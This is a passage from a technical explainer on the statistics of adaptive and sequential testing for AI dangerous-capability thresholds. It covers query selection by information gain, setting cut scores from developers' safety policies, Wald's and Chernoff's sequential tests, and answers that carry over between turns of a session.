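where P̄ is the success probability averaged over the posterior, and the second term averages the entropy itself over the posterior. The first term measures how unsure the evaluator is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the evaluator would still be if θ were known, which is pure noise as far as θ is concerned. A good query has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if θ were known.

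In the running example, a first query with a = 1 and difficulty 0 has P̄ = ½, so the first term is 0.693. The second term is 0.599, so most of the uncertainty about the answer is noise and the gain is only 0.094 nats.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, the calculation uses the same grid as averaged Fisher information and needs about as much computing. It needs much more if the outcome has very many possible values, for example if the evaluator uses a whole transcript instead of a score. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the standard method then has to run a second simulation inside the first. In most problems its mean squared error falls only as the two-thirds power of the computing effort, so cutting that error by a factor of 100 takes about 1,000 times as much computing, compared with 100 times for an ordinary simulation.

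Unlike the trace, expected information gain stays the same under any one-to-one rescaling of θ. It also works for almost any quantity that depends on θ, including whether the model is above the cut score.

### When the scores agree, and when they don't

If the posterior is narrow, it hardly matters which score the evaluator uses. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proves that for one ability

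gain ≈ ½ × (posterior variance) × I(θ̂)

where θ̂ is the posterior mean, and the error is at most a constant times the average cubed distance of θ from that mean. As the posterior narrows, this error shrinks faster than the gain. The posterior variance is the same for every query in the bank, so ranking queries by expected gain comes to the same thing as ranking them by Fisher information at θ̂.

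The three scores can each rank the queries differently when the posterior is wide. The table compares four queries under a normal posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Query | Information at the estimate | Information averaged over the posterior | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.250 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| a = 4, b = 0 | 4.000 | 1.46 | 0.40 |
| a = 4, b = 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
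| a = 10, b = 1 | 0.005 | 2.42 | 0.36 |

The query with a = 10 ranks last by the first score and first by the second, averaged Fisher information. Averaged Fisher information overrates this query because it grows roughly in proportion to a, without limit, even though one answer can reveal only a limited amount.

The query with a = 4 and b = 0 shows the problem more clearly. Its Fisher information at the estimate is 16 × ¼ = 4. If the posterior were normal before and after the answer, its precision (one over the variance) would rise from 1 to 5. The entropy of a normal distribution falls by half the logarithm of that ratio, so the predicted gain is ½ ln(1 + 4) ≈ 0.80 nats. A yes-or-no answer can't provide that much information, because its entropy is at most 0.69 nats. The actual gain is 0.40 nats, half the predicted gain. The standard deviation after the answer is 0.68, compared with 0.45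 under the normal approximation.

The error depends on the discrimination a multiplied by the posterior standard deviation. When this product is 1, the normal approximation gives a gain of 0.11 nats, while the actual gain is 0.09. When it is 2, the approximate and actual gains are 0.35 and 0.23, and when it is 10 they are 1.63 and 0.56. If the queries have a = 1 and the prior is standard normal, the approximation is therefore tolerable from the start. With a = 4, it becomes equally good only once the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.25.

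In practice, it is best to choose early queries by expected information gain and not to take precision figures from the Fisher formula at that stage. There is little reason to switch to another score later, since expected gain takes hardly any more computation when answers are pass-or-fail.

Averaged Fisher information can be even more misleading when the posterior has two peaks. For example, with the earlier prior centred on 0 and 2, the evaluator might choose between two queries with a = 4, one at difficulty 0 and one at difficulty 1. Averaged Fisher information is 1.76 for difficulty 0 and 0.37 for difficulty 1, because hardly any plausible ability is close to 1. But the query at difficulty 1 separates the peaks, since a model near 0 almost always fails it and a model near 2 almost always passes. Its expected information gain is 0.59 nats, compared with 0.25 for the query at difficulty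 0.

de Montella and Sager (2026), in *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design*, saw a similar pattern in simulated physical systems where the experimenter fixes the whole design in advance. Their approximations to expected information gain were competitive with Fisher criteria when uncertainty was close to normal, and had a clearer advantage when the prior was not normal or had several peaks.

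### Greedy selection against planning ahead

A greedy choice could in principle be a poor one, because a query that is second-best now might lead to a much better one later. But the computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly. With 1,000 pass-or-fail queries in the bank, there are 2,000 combinations of first query and answer. Looking one extra step ahead means scoring 1,000 follow-up queries for each combination, or two million cases, and looking two extra steps ahead means scoring four billion.

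Kujala's main theorem says that planning gains nothing in the long run. As greedy selection by expected information gain continues, the average Fisher information per query approaches the best value that any mix of the available queries offers at the true ability. For a single θ, this is just the information of the best query. No other strategy, however far ahead it plans, can have a higher limit. The conditions include the following:

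- Ability lies in a bounded range, and for any two abilities some query has different answer probabilities.
- The answer probabilities vary smoothly with ability, and the prior density is positive and continuous around the true value.
- Answers are independent given ability.

The choices also needn't be exactly optimal, as long as the ratio of their expected gain to the best available gain approaches one on almost all trials.

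When the posterior has several peaks, the theorem's optimality result applies only to the region around the true value. Kujala notes that information maximisation shrinks the weight of a false peak only roughly in proportion to one over the number of queries. A distant false peak can therefore keep the overall posterior variance above what the normal approximation implies, even after the posterior looks normal near the true value.

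Kujala extends the theorem to queries with different costs. The evaluator should choose the query with the highest expected gain divided by expected cost, which is also optimal in the long run for a given total cost. Suppose a $48 agent task with a = 2 has an expected gain of 0.23 nats and a $5 task with a = 1 has 0.09. The $5 task is expected to give almost four times as much information per dollar, although it gives less per query.

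For several abilities, Li and Zhao prove comparable results for two greedy rules, which they call GI0 and GI1. Both use the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ and a criterion G, such as the trace for A-optimality or the log-determinant for D-optimality. GI0 tries out each candidate q and picks the one that minimises

G( [ (I₁ + … + Iₙ + I_q) / (n + 1) ]⁻¹ )

where I₁ to Iₙ are the information matrices of the queries already asked, evaluated at θ̂. GI1 replaces this with a first-order approximation. For the logistic model it picks the largest P(1 − P)**a**ᵀΣ²**a** under the trace criterion and the largest P(1 − P)**a**ᵀΣ**a** under the log-determinant, where Σ is now the inverse of the average information so far. The second formula is the D-optimal choice from before, so GI0 and GI1 always agree under that criterion. With a single ability, both reduce to Lord's rule.

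GI1 takes less computing time than GI0. Li and Zhao show that with k queries and p abilities, the work per round grows as kp³ for GI0. For GI1 with the logistic model, it grows as kp² + p³, which is about a tenth as much with 1,000 queries and ten abilities. With two or three abilities, the difference is negligible.

Choosing queries by the trace of the information can leave an ability unmeasured. Li and Zhao prove that these two rules avoid this problem, even though neither sets aside queries for exploration. A neglected ability has a large variance in the inverse matrix Σ, which raises the score of any query that measures it. The share of each query approaches its share in the optimal mix if that mix is unique, and the estimates become normal with the smallest large-sample error that the chosen criterion allows. In a simulation with two abilities and three kinds of query, both rules did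 better than random selection and about as well as a benchmark that knew the true abilities and hence the ideal mix.

Li and Zhao require a bounded range of abilities with the true value inside it. For the logistic model, the bank's discriminations must also cover every ability, and so must those of the first few queries. Most importantly for red-teaming, each answer must depend only on ability and the current query, which rules out attacks that build up over several turns.

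The optimal mix also assumes that the evaluator can repeat a query and get an independent answer. A language model set to give its most likely reply will normally repeat itself, and even a model that answers with some randomness may reliably pass one task for reasons unrelated to its general ability. In a real bank, the best queries therefore run out, and the long-run theorems are little help in choosing which 60 queries to send. An evaluator can check whether planning ahead would help by simulating selection with and without it on the actual bank.

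Greedy scores also cause a problem when tasks run in parallel, because the evaluator must choose several queries before seeing any answers. Scoring each query separately counts the information they share more than once. Under the standard normal prior, one query with a = 4 and difficulty 0 has an expected gain of 0.40 nats, but two such queries together have an expected gain of 0.59 nats, not 0.80. The evaluator should score the batch as a whole, or add queries one at a time and count only the information each adds to those already chosen.

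### When the whole bank is too easy

Adaptive selection can only choose among the queries in the bank, so it is no better than drawing at random when they are all equally uninformative. Suppose a strong new model has a 95% chance of passing each query. With a = 1, the information per query falls from 0.25 to 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. Reaching a standard deviation of 0.25 would then take at least 316 queries instead of 60.

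However discriminating a query is, its answer can't provide more information about ability, on average, than the answer's entropy. If the evaluator can already predict success with 95% confidence, that limit is 0.20 nats. At 99% confidence, it is 0.06 nats.

Some variation in difficulty helps a little. If success rates in the bank range from 90% to 99% and a = 1, the hardest queries have about nine times the information of the easiest, and any sensible selection rule will find them. But even the hardest have only 0.09 units of information each. Likewise, a bank of tasks that the model nearly always fails can show that the model is weaker than the tasks require, but not by how much.

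The remedy is to write new queries near the model's level, but a new query has no estimates of a and b, so the evaluator has no response model to score it with.

### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

One way round this is to have a second language model predict the answers. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, developed such a method for conversations in which a language model questions a user. In their main test, the game 20 Questions, the unknown θ is not a number but a hidden animal, object or celebrity. Each round has five steps:

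1. The questioning model proposes a varied set of hypotheses about θ, given the answers so far. It then checks each against every earlier answer and discards those that make any of them too unlikely. The remaining hypotheses get equal weight.
2. The same model writes a set of candidate questions.
3. For each pair of hypothesis and question, the program reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer if that hypothesis is true.
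4. The program averages these probabilities over the hypotheses and takes the entropy of the result. It subtracts the average entropy under the individual hypotheses, and asks the question with the largest difference.
5. The answer joins the history, and the next round begins.

Step 4 applies the formula for expected information gain to sampled hypotheses instead of a grid of abilities. It requires one probability reading for each hypothesis on each question.

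Choudhury and colleagues illustrate why both entropies are needed. When the hidden person might be Barack Obama, Elvis Presley or Banksy, the answer to "Is this person European?" is uncertain at first (0.97 bits) but nearly certain once the person is known (0.17 bits), so the gain is 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain at first (0.89 bits) and stays uncertain once the person is known (0.88 bits), so the gain is only 0.01 bits. A method that used only the first entropy would rate the two questions about equally. Red-team prompts with ambiguous scoring have the same defect, because the evaluator can't predict the result but learns little from it.

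Across six language models and three sets of 100 targets, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask good questions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it identified 86% of celebrities. That fell to 64% when the method used only the first entropy, and to 52% when it skipped the check against earlier answers. When GPT-4o saw the same candidate questions and chose the one it judged most informative, it identified 50%. The explicit calculation therefore improved the choice of questions, even though all the probabilities came from the same model.

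For capability testing, the hypotheses could describe models at different levels, and the helper model would estimate how likely each is to pass a new task. The 20 Questions results don't show that such estimates would be accurate. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models were overconfident about a few hypotheses and often proposed ones that contradicted earlier answers, so the method has to filter them. The method kept its advantage when a different language model gave the answers, but this was measured by whether the final guess was right, and an evaluator deciding about a threshold also needs accurate probabilities. It is safer to use the helper model to write and rank new tasks, and then calibrate them on earlier models before counting them towards θ.

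## Deciding whether the model is past the threshold

To decide whether the model is past the threshold, the evaluator needs a cut score c to compare with the estimate of θ. The running example assumes c = 1. Developers describe their thresholds in terms of what a model could do or help someone do, so somebody has to turn that description into a number.

### From a written threshold to a cut score

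Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.) Three of the largest developers currently word their thresholds like this:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
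- Google sets its threshold for cyber attacks at enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing the individual steps.

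None of these thresholds is a score on a test. Google's wording is the furthest from one, because expected harm depends on how many attackers there are, what tools they already have and how good the defences are. If any of these changes, the cut score moves, even if the model's ability stays the same. OpenAI's wording is closer to a test, since it describes things the model does by itself, but someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how often an attack must succeed. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation, and no set of queries to the model can establish that.

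Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting from the decision the evaluation will inform. The evaluator first establishes who will use the result and for what, then describes the threat, identifies the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and finally sets the level at which each becomes dangerous. In their example threat, software developers who work at critical infrastructure and have no security training use an AI system to attack it. The critical capability is moving between machines inside a network. A possible threshold, specific enough to build tasks around, is doing so with malicious code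 that standard security software will probably miss. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold during test design, because a dispute does much more damage once the results are in.

Even a threshold this specific has to be placed on the ability scale. One way is the Angoff method from educational testing, in which experts estimate how often a test-taker who just meets the standard would pass each query. For a query with a = 1 and difficulty 0.5, an estimate of 62% gives c = 1 under the response model, while 50% gives 0.5 and 75% gives 1.6. Experts can reasonably disagree by that much, because they have to imagine a borderline model that nobody has observed.

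Another approach uses earlier models whose effects are known. Suppose trials with volunteers showed no real benefit from a model with ability 0.5 and a large benefit from a model with ability 1.5. The cut score c is then somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. If every value in that range is equally plausible, c has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

### Uncertainty about the cut score

The decision depends on the difference θ − c, so errors in both numbers matter. If the errors are independent, their variances add. With a standard deviation of 0.25 for ability and 0.30 for the cut score,

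√(0.25² + 0.30²) = 0.39

Suppose the posterior mean for ability is 1.5 and the best guess for c is 1. If c were exactly 1, the probability that the model is past the threshold would be 98%. Including the uncertainty in c lowers it to 90%.

More queries help only a little. Going from 60 matched queries with a = 1 to 252 can at best halve the error in the ability estimate, to 0.125. The combined standard deviation then falls from 0.39 to 0.33, and if the estimate stays at 1.5, the probability that the model is past the threshold rises to 94%. Measuring ability perfectly would raise it to 95%. More queries can't reduce the 0.30 uncertainty about c, because the model's answers don't show how much ability the harm requires. Halving that uncertainty would lower the combined standard deviation to 0.29, a larger reduction than the 192 extra queries can give. An evaluator in this position should spend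 the money on another trial with volunteers or on more work with the expert panel.

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels as a safety buffer. They should flag a model that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and Google may adjust them if progress is too fast for the buffer. The buffer can also allow for error in the cut score if it is wide enough. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.30, an alert at c − 0.6 leaves about a 2% chance that the true cut score is below the alert.

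### A threshold in units of human time

METR's time horizon seems to avoid the problem of translation. An AI's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the AI completes half the time. A threshold such as "can do tasks that take a professional a full working day" would then convert directly into a cut score. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard method of fitting a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time, then finding the time at which the predicted success rate is one half. Log human time replaces the difficulty b.

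Such a threshold has to specify a success rate as well as a time. On the fitted curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and s is the steepness. The AI's success rate is 80% at t = h × 4^(−1/s). With s = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a threshold of eight hours at 80% reliability requires the same ability as one of 32 hours at 50%.

The conversion also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a curve that can bend but never falls, shared by all the AIs. In a second version, they also gave each task its own difficulty, with a shared effect for families of similar tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat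 between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to the straight line elsewhere. Both versions predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line on all 12 measures, and much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

In the flat range, human time exaggerates differences in ability. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, it is much easier for an AI to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a developer sets a threshold at 20 minutes and an alert at 5, a model that triggers the alert may need only a slight improvement to pass the threshold, because tasks of 5 and 20 minutes are about equally hard for an AI. A small error in measuring ability also becomes a large error in minutes. But it hardly matters whether the developer picks 5 or 20 minutes for the threshold itself, since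 both correspond to nearly the same c.

The AIs with horizons in this range are mostly from the GPT-4 era, so a developer is unlikely to put a danger threshold there now. But METR's tasks go up to only about 30 hours of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the straight line. There could be another flat stretch where a developer wants to set a threshold. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

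After rescaling, the abilities from the second version match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. For threshold decisions, this suggests setting the cut score on the ability scale and using human time only to explain it.

### Queries that separate the two sides

For an estimate, the best query is one that matches the model's ability. For a decision, the evaluator wants queries that a model just above the cut score and a model just below it would answer differently. The standard measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a query's success probability is P₁ at ability θ₁ and P₀ at ability θ₀, the divergence is

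KL = P₁ ln(P₁/P₀) + (1 − P₁) ln((1 − P₁)/(1 − P₀))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average amount, in nats, by which one answer favours ability θ₁ over ability θ₀ when θ₁ is true. If the two abilities are close, it is roughly half the Fisher information times the squared distance between them. For a model near the cut score, the same queries are therefore good for estimating its ability and for deciding whether it is past the threshold.

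Take two abilities, 0.5 above and 0.5 below the cut score. With a = 1 and difficulty equal to c, the stronger model passes 62% of the time and the weaker one 38%, and the divergence is 0.122 nats. On a query two units easier, the success rates are 92% and 82%, and the divergence is only 0.047 nats. The evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many of the easier queries for the same evidence. (A failure is evidence of low ability only if the model tried, so refusals need separate treatment.)

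### The sequential probability ratio test

An evaluator who only has to decide can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald worked out how to do this during the Second World War, in the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator names two abilities, here θ₁ = c + 0.5 and θ₀ = c − 0.5, and chooses a false-alarm rate f for models at θ₀ and a miss rate m for models at θ₁. After each answer, the evaluator adds the logarithm of (probability of that answer at θ₁)/(probability at θ₀) to a running total. There are two stopping points:

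- If the total reaches ln((1 − m)/f), the model counts as above the threshold.
- If it falls to ln(m/(1 − f)), the model counts as below.

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. For queries with a = 1 and difficulty c, each success adds 0.5 and each failure subtracts 0.5, so the evaluator stops when the numbers of successes and failures differ by six.

If the model's ability is 0.5 above or below the cut score, the sequential test takes about 22 queries on average. A fixed-length test that decides by majority needs about 42 for the same error rates. At $48 per task, the average in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the sequential test costs roughly $1,060 and the fixed-length test roughly $2,000. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low can use fewer queries on average at either of these two abilities.

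| Distance of ability from the cut score | Average number of queries | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | – |
| 0.5 | 22 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 13 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8 | under 0.001% |

*Sequential test with a = 1 and every difficulty at the cut score, stopping at a lead of six.*

The test saves the most queries on models that are clearly above or below the threshold, because a fixed-length test would keep querying them after the answer was obvious. Models close to the threshold can take many more queries than average. A model exactly at the threshold has about a 4% chance of needing more than 100, so an evaluator with a limited budget needs a maximum test length and a rule for classifying models that are still undecided when they reach it. The cautious rule is to treat them as above the threshold.

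The evaluator also chooses the gap between θ₁ and θ₀. Keeping the same error rates for abilities only 0.25 from the cut score raises the average from 22 queries to about 87. There is little point in such a narrow gap if the cut score itself is uncertain by 0.30. With better queries (a = 2) and the original gap, the average falls to about six.

All these figures assume a supply of different queries at the right difficulty. Running one query many times is a poor substitute because the results tend to agree. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's repeated runs on a task had the same outcome for 83% of AI-task pairs, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs.

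### Chernoff's design

Wald's test takes the queries as given. Herman Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) adds a rule for choosing them. After each answer, the evaluator estimates the model's ability as the value that makes the answers so far most probable. The evaluator then picks the query that best separates this estimate from the abilities on the other side of the cut score, judged by the ability that is hardest to rule out. When ability is a single number θ, that is the one nearest the estimate. Testing stops when the evidence against every ability on the other side is strong enough. Chernoff proved that, for a finite set of possible states, no procedure does better in the limit where the burden of another query is negligible compared with the harm of a wrong decision.

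For the logistic model with a = 1, the design sets the difficulty about a third of the way from the estimate to the nearest ability on the other side of the threshold. Suppose the estimate is −1 and the lowest ability that counts as dangerous is 1. The best difficulty is then about −0.35, and one answer gives 0.47 nats of evidence on average. A query matched to the estimate gives 0.43, and one at difficulty 1 gives 0.33. Choosing queries to decide rather than to estimate therefore makes little difference here, and most of the saving comes from stopping early.

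The choice of query matters more with a = 4, where the best query gives 4.9 nats and the one matched to the estimate gives 3.3. The larger figure depends on the response model's assumption that a strong model almost never fails such an easy query, and one accidental failure by the tested model would badly mislead the evaluator.

Chernoff's design has two practical weaknesses. Like Lord's rule, it treats an uncertain estimate as the truth, which can waste the first few queries. It also needs a gap between the two sides of the cut score, because the divergence shrinks to zero as the two abilities approach each other. The evaluator therefore has to accept either decision within a band around the cut score, as in Wald's test.

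### Counting the prompts a model passes reliably

Some thresholds are easier to express as a count, such as the number of attack tasks that a model completes reliably. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a sequential method for such counts that needs no calibrated item bank or results from earlier models.

Each prompt has its own success rate p, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 because a language model's output varies from run to run. The prior for p is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), a standard family for unknown probabilities. After r successes in n runs, the posterior is Beta(α + r, β + n − r). The quantity of interest is W, the number of prompts whose success rate exceeds a set level ν. If γ is the posterior probability that a given prompt's rate is at or below ν, then

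variance of W = sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts

The evaluator next runs the prompt whose answer should reduce this variance most.

With ν = 0.9 and a uniform prior, a prompt that has never been run has γ = 0.9, and one run should reduce the variance by 0.008. A prompt that has passed five times out of five has γ = 0.53 and an expected reduction of 0.017. If a prompt has failed five times out of five, its rate is almost certainly below 0.9, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from another run. The method therefore chooses the prompt with five passes, because its status is the most uncertain of the three.

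Kher and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, each with a different OpenAI model or pair of models:

- MT-Bench, with 80 prompts, where a success means that a judge prefers the first of two models' replies.
- JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful prompts, where a success is a refusal.
- ALFWorld, with 15 simulated household tasks for an agent.
- GAIA, with 27 questions that an agent answers by searching the web.

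Compared with a baseline that cycles through the prompts in order, the greedy version of the method needed 43–44% fewer generations on average to estimate W on the two agent benchmarks, and more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench. Thompson sampling, a version that adds random exploration, did slightly worse than the greedy one.

On JailbreakBench, adaptive selection gained little. The level was ν = 0.95, and the model refused most prompts more than 95% of the time. With a uniform prior, the evaluator needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that one prompt's rate is above 0.95. Nearly every prompt needed many runs, so the adaptive methods spread their runs much as the baseline did. With ν at 0.8 or lower, where 13 refusals in a row are enough, the greedy method saved 54–84%.

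The experiments also show why a threshold should say how reliable a success has to be. In a single run, the GAIA agent answered 17 of the 27 questions correctly. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a success rate above 0.9 was only six. For a dangerous capability the bias can go the other way, since an attacker who can retry may be content with a much lower success rate. (Kher and colleagues also estimate the success rate on the worst prompt, which belongs with the search for rare failures.)

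The same approach can compare a new model with an older one, which is useful if the threshold is "clearly more capable than its predecessor". In a simulation with an average of half a run per prompt for each model, choosing prompts jointly for the two models identified the better one in 84% of cases, compared with 73% for the baseline.

The method treats the prompts as independent, so success on one hacking task has no effect on the estimates for the others. This avoids the assumptions of a response model but loses its main advantage, the ability to predict the remaining answers from a few. The count describes only the prompts in the set. An evaluator still has to argue that passing, say, ten of them corresponds to the threshold.

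### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian stopping method from the UK AI Security Institute, released as the software package optstop. Optstop tracks a posterior interval for the success rate, set at 97% by default. It stops repeating an item, or testing a whole task, once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. If that would take too long, a fallback rule stops when the interval is barely narrowing. Like Kher and colleagues' method, optstop needs no calibrated bank.

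The validation covered nine settings: three types of score, each at low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and 10 runs per item. Pilditch completed all the runs and recorded where the program would have stopped. With a target width of 0.05, it would have cut 57–97% of the trials. The average difference between the shortened and full scores was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.022. The reduction in trials was largest where the model nearly always failed or nearly always did well, because such scores vary less.

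Early stopping is risky when a model almost always fails, since the first rare success may come just after the test ends. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Pilditch therefore has the program treat the interval as five times wider than it is. The nine main settings did not trigger this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

A rule that stops at a set interval width can run longer than a threshold decision needs, or stop before the decision is settled. Suppose the cut is a success rate of 50% and the model's true rate is 80%. Narrowing a 97% interval to a width of 0.05 takes about 1,200 independent trials, while the sequential test with a lead of six would put the model above the cut after about ten. An interval from 0.48 to 0.53 is narrow enough for the program to stop, but it leaves open whether the rate is above 50%. Stopping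 on width makes sense if the evaluator wants to publish a score or hasn't yet settled the cut, but once the cut is set, the stopping rule should use it.

### When the two errors have unequal costs

Gekker and colleagues describe the consequences of each kind of error. If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the decisions that follow can carry serious risks. If it is too strict, it restricts a useful model needlessly, and people may stop trusting the evaluation by the time a real danger appears.

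OpenAI had to make this trade-off with its model Astra in 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, so a false alarm at the Critical level slows the developer's own work. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities and was pausing some work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI accepted the delay and expense for several weeks because Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September, after further evaluations,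 it concluded that Astra did.

Decision theory makes this kind of caution precise. The evaluator should treat the model as past the threshold whenever the probability that it is exceeds

(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are warranted when the chance that the model is above the cut score exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. In the running example, the prior already puts that chance at 16%, so safeguards are the default unless testing shows they are unnecessary.

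The amount of testing needed to clear a model depends heavily on the prior. With the standard prior, if the model fails two queries of difficulty 1 in a row, the probability that it is past the threshold falls to 4.6%, just low enough to clear it. With a prior centred on the cut score, which might suit a new frontier model, the evaluator needs five failures in a row. A regulator should therefore be wary of a clearance based on a few answers and a prior that the developer chose.

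Wald's test can treat one kind of error as worse than the other without a prior, because the evaluator sets a separate rate for each. With a 1% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the evaluator declares the model above the threshold when successes outnumber failures by five, and below it only when failures outnumber successes by nine. The test takes about 20 queries on average for a model 0.5 above the cut score and 32 for a model 0.5 below, because clearing a model requires stronger evidence than flagging one.

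Uncertainty about the cut score also makes models harder to clear. With a 4.8% limit and an error of 0.25 in ability, the estimate has to be at least 0.42 below the cut score c if c is known exactly. If c also has an uncertainty of 0.30, the estimate has to be at least 0.65 below the best guess for c. A developer with a vague threshold will therefore have to apply safeguards to some models that a clearer threshold would have exempted.

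## When answers depend on earlier prompts

The calculations so far multiply together one probability per answer. This is correct only if, for a given ability, earlier queries don't affect later answers. Whether they do depends mainly on how the evaluator runs the test.

- If every query gets a fresh session, the model can't see earlier prompts or its own replies. The classical assumption is then normally reasonable, provided the evaluator switches off any memory feature that carries notes between sessions.
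- If several queries share one conversation, the model reads everything that came before each new prompt. Many attacks rely on this, for example by opening with harmless questions and building up to the harmful one.
- An agent may work in an environment that keeps its changes. If it finds a password during one hacking task, the next task may become trivial. Clearing the conversation doesn't help, because the password is still in a file.

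### Information that depends on the history

Write Hₖ for the history after k queries. By the chain rule of probability, the likelihood of the answers is

P(y₁ | θ, q₁) · P(y₂ | θ, q₂, H₁) · … · P(yₙ | θ, qₙ, Hₙ₋₁)

This needs no independence assumption. The rest of the derivation is the same as for independent answers, because each slope of the log-likelihood still averages to zero given the history. The total information is therefore again a sum with one term per query:

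E[Iₙ] = E[I(θ; q₁) + I(θ; q₂ | H₁) + … + I(θ; qₙ | Hₙ₋₁)]

Each term is a conditional Fisher information. For a pass-or-fail answer with success probability P given the actual history, it is the squared slope of P with respect to θ, divided by P(1 − P). The posterior Cramér-Rao bound is still 1/(J + E[Iₙ]) when answers are dependent, as long as the response model correctly describes how the history changes them.

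Engineers who track aircraft have the same problem, because radar errors are correlated when measurements follow one another quickly. *Posterior Cramér-Rao Bounds for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Filtering with Finitely Correlated Noise* (Wang and Shen, 2018) derives an approximate version of the bound in which each measurement's probability is conditional on the previous few measurements. In two tracking examples, accounting for the correlation markedly changed both the bound and the number of sensors needed to reach a given accuracy.

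When answers depend on earlier prompts, the information a query provides depends on the answers before it. Suppose that each success adds 2 to the log-odds of success on the next query, and that the evaluator knows this. For a model with θ = 0, a query with a = 1 and difficulty 0 provides 0.25 units of information after a failure. After a success, the model passes it 88% of the time and it provides only 0.105 units. For a query of difficulty 2, these two values are reversed. The evaluator can therefore still get 0.25 units from every query by using difficulty 2 after each success and difficulty 0 after each failure. Each query also affects the answers to later ones, so the information in its own answer is only part of its value.

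### Carry-over of unknown size

In practice, the evaluator won't know how large the carry-over is. A simple response model adds a term for the previous outcome:

log-odds of success on query k = a(θ − bₖ) + γyₖ₋₁

Here yₖ₋₁ is 1 if the model passed the previous query and 0 if it failed, and γ (gamma) is the size of the carry-over. There are now two unknowns, so the information from an answer is a two-by-two matrix. Suppose that a = 1, the queries are perfectly matched and the true value of γ is 0. The model then passes half the queries, and the average information per query is

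| | θ | γ |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| γ | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If the evaluator knew γ, each query would provide the usual 0.25 units about ability. If γ is unknown, part of that information goes into separating the two effects. What remains for θ is the top-left entry minus the square of the off-diagonal entry divided by the bottom-right one:

0.25 − 0.125²/0.125 = 0.125

The information about θ is halved even though there is no carry-over, because the evaluator can't rule carry-over out. Only half the answers come after failures and measure θ alone, while the rest come after successes and measure θ + γ.

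Reaching an error of 0.25 in ability then takes at least 120 matched queries instead of 60. If earlier models suggest that γ is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, this prior knowledge lowers the minimum to 96.

The loss depends on which ability the evaluator wants to know. In this model, θ describes performance at the start of a session or just after a failure. The tested model's average level during the conversation is θ + γ/2, and each query still provides 0.25 units of information about that average. An evaluator who ignores carry-over and keeps matching queries to the running estimate will in effect estimate θ + γ/2 while calling it θ. With γ = 1, the estimate will be too high by 0.5, no matter how many queries the evaluator sends.

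### What correlated turns are worth

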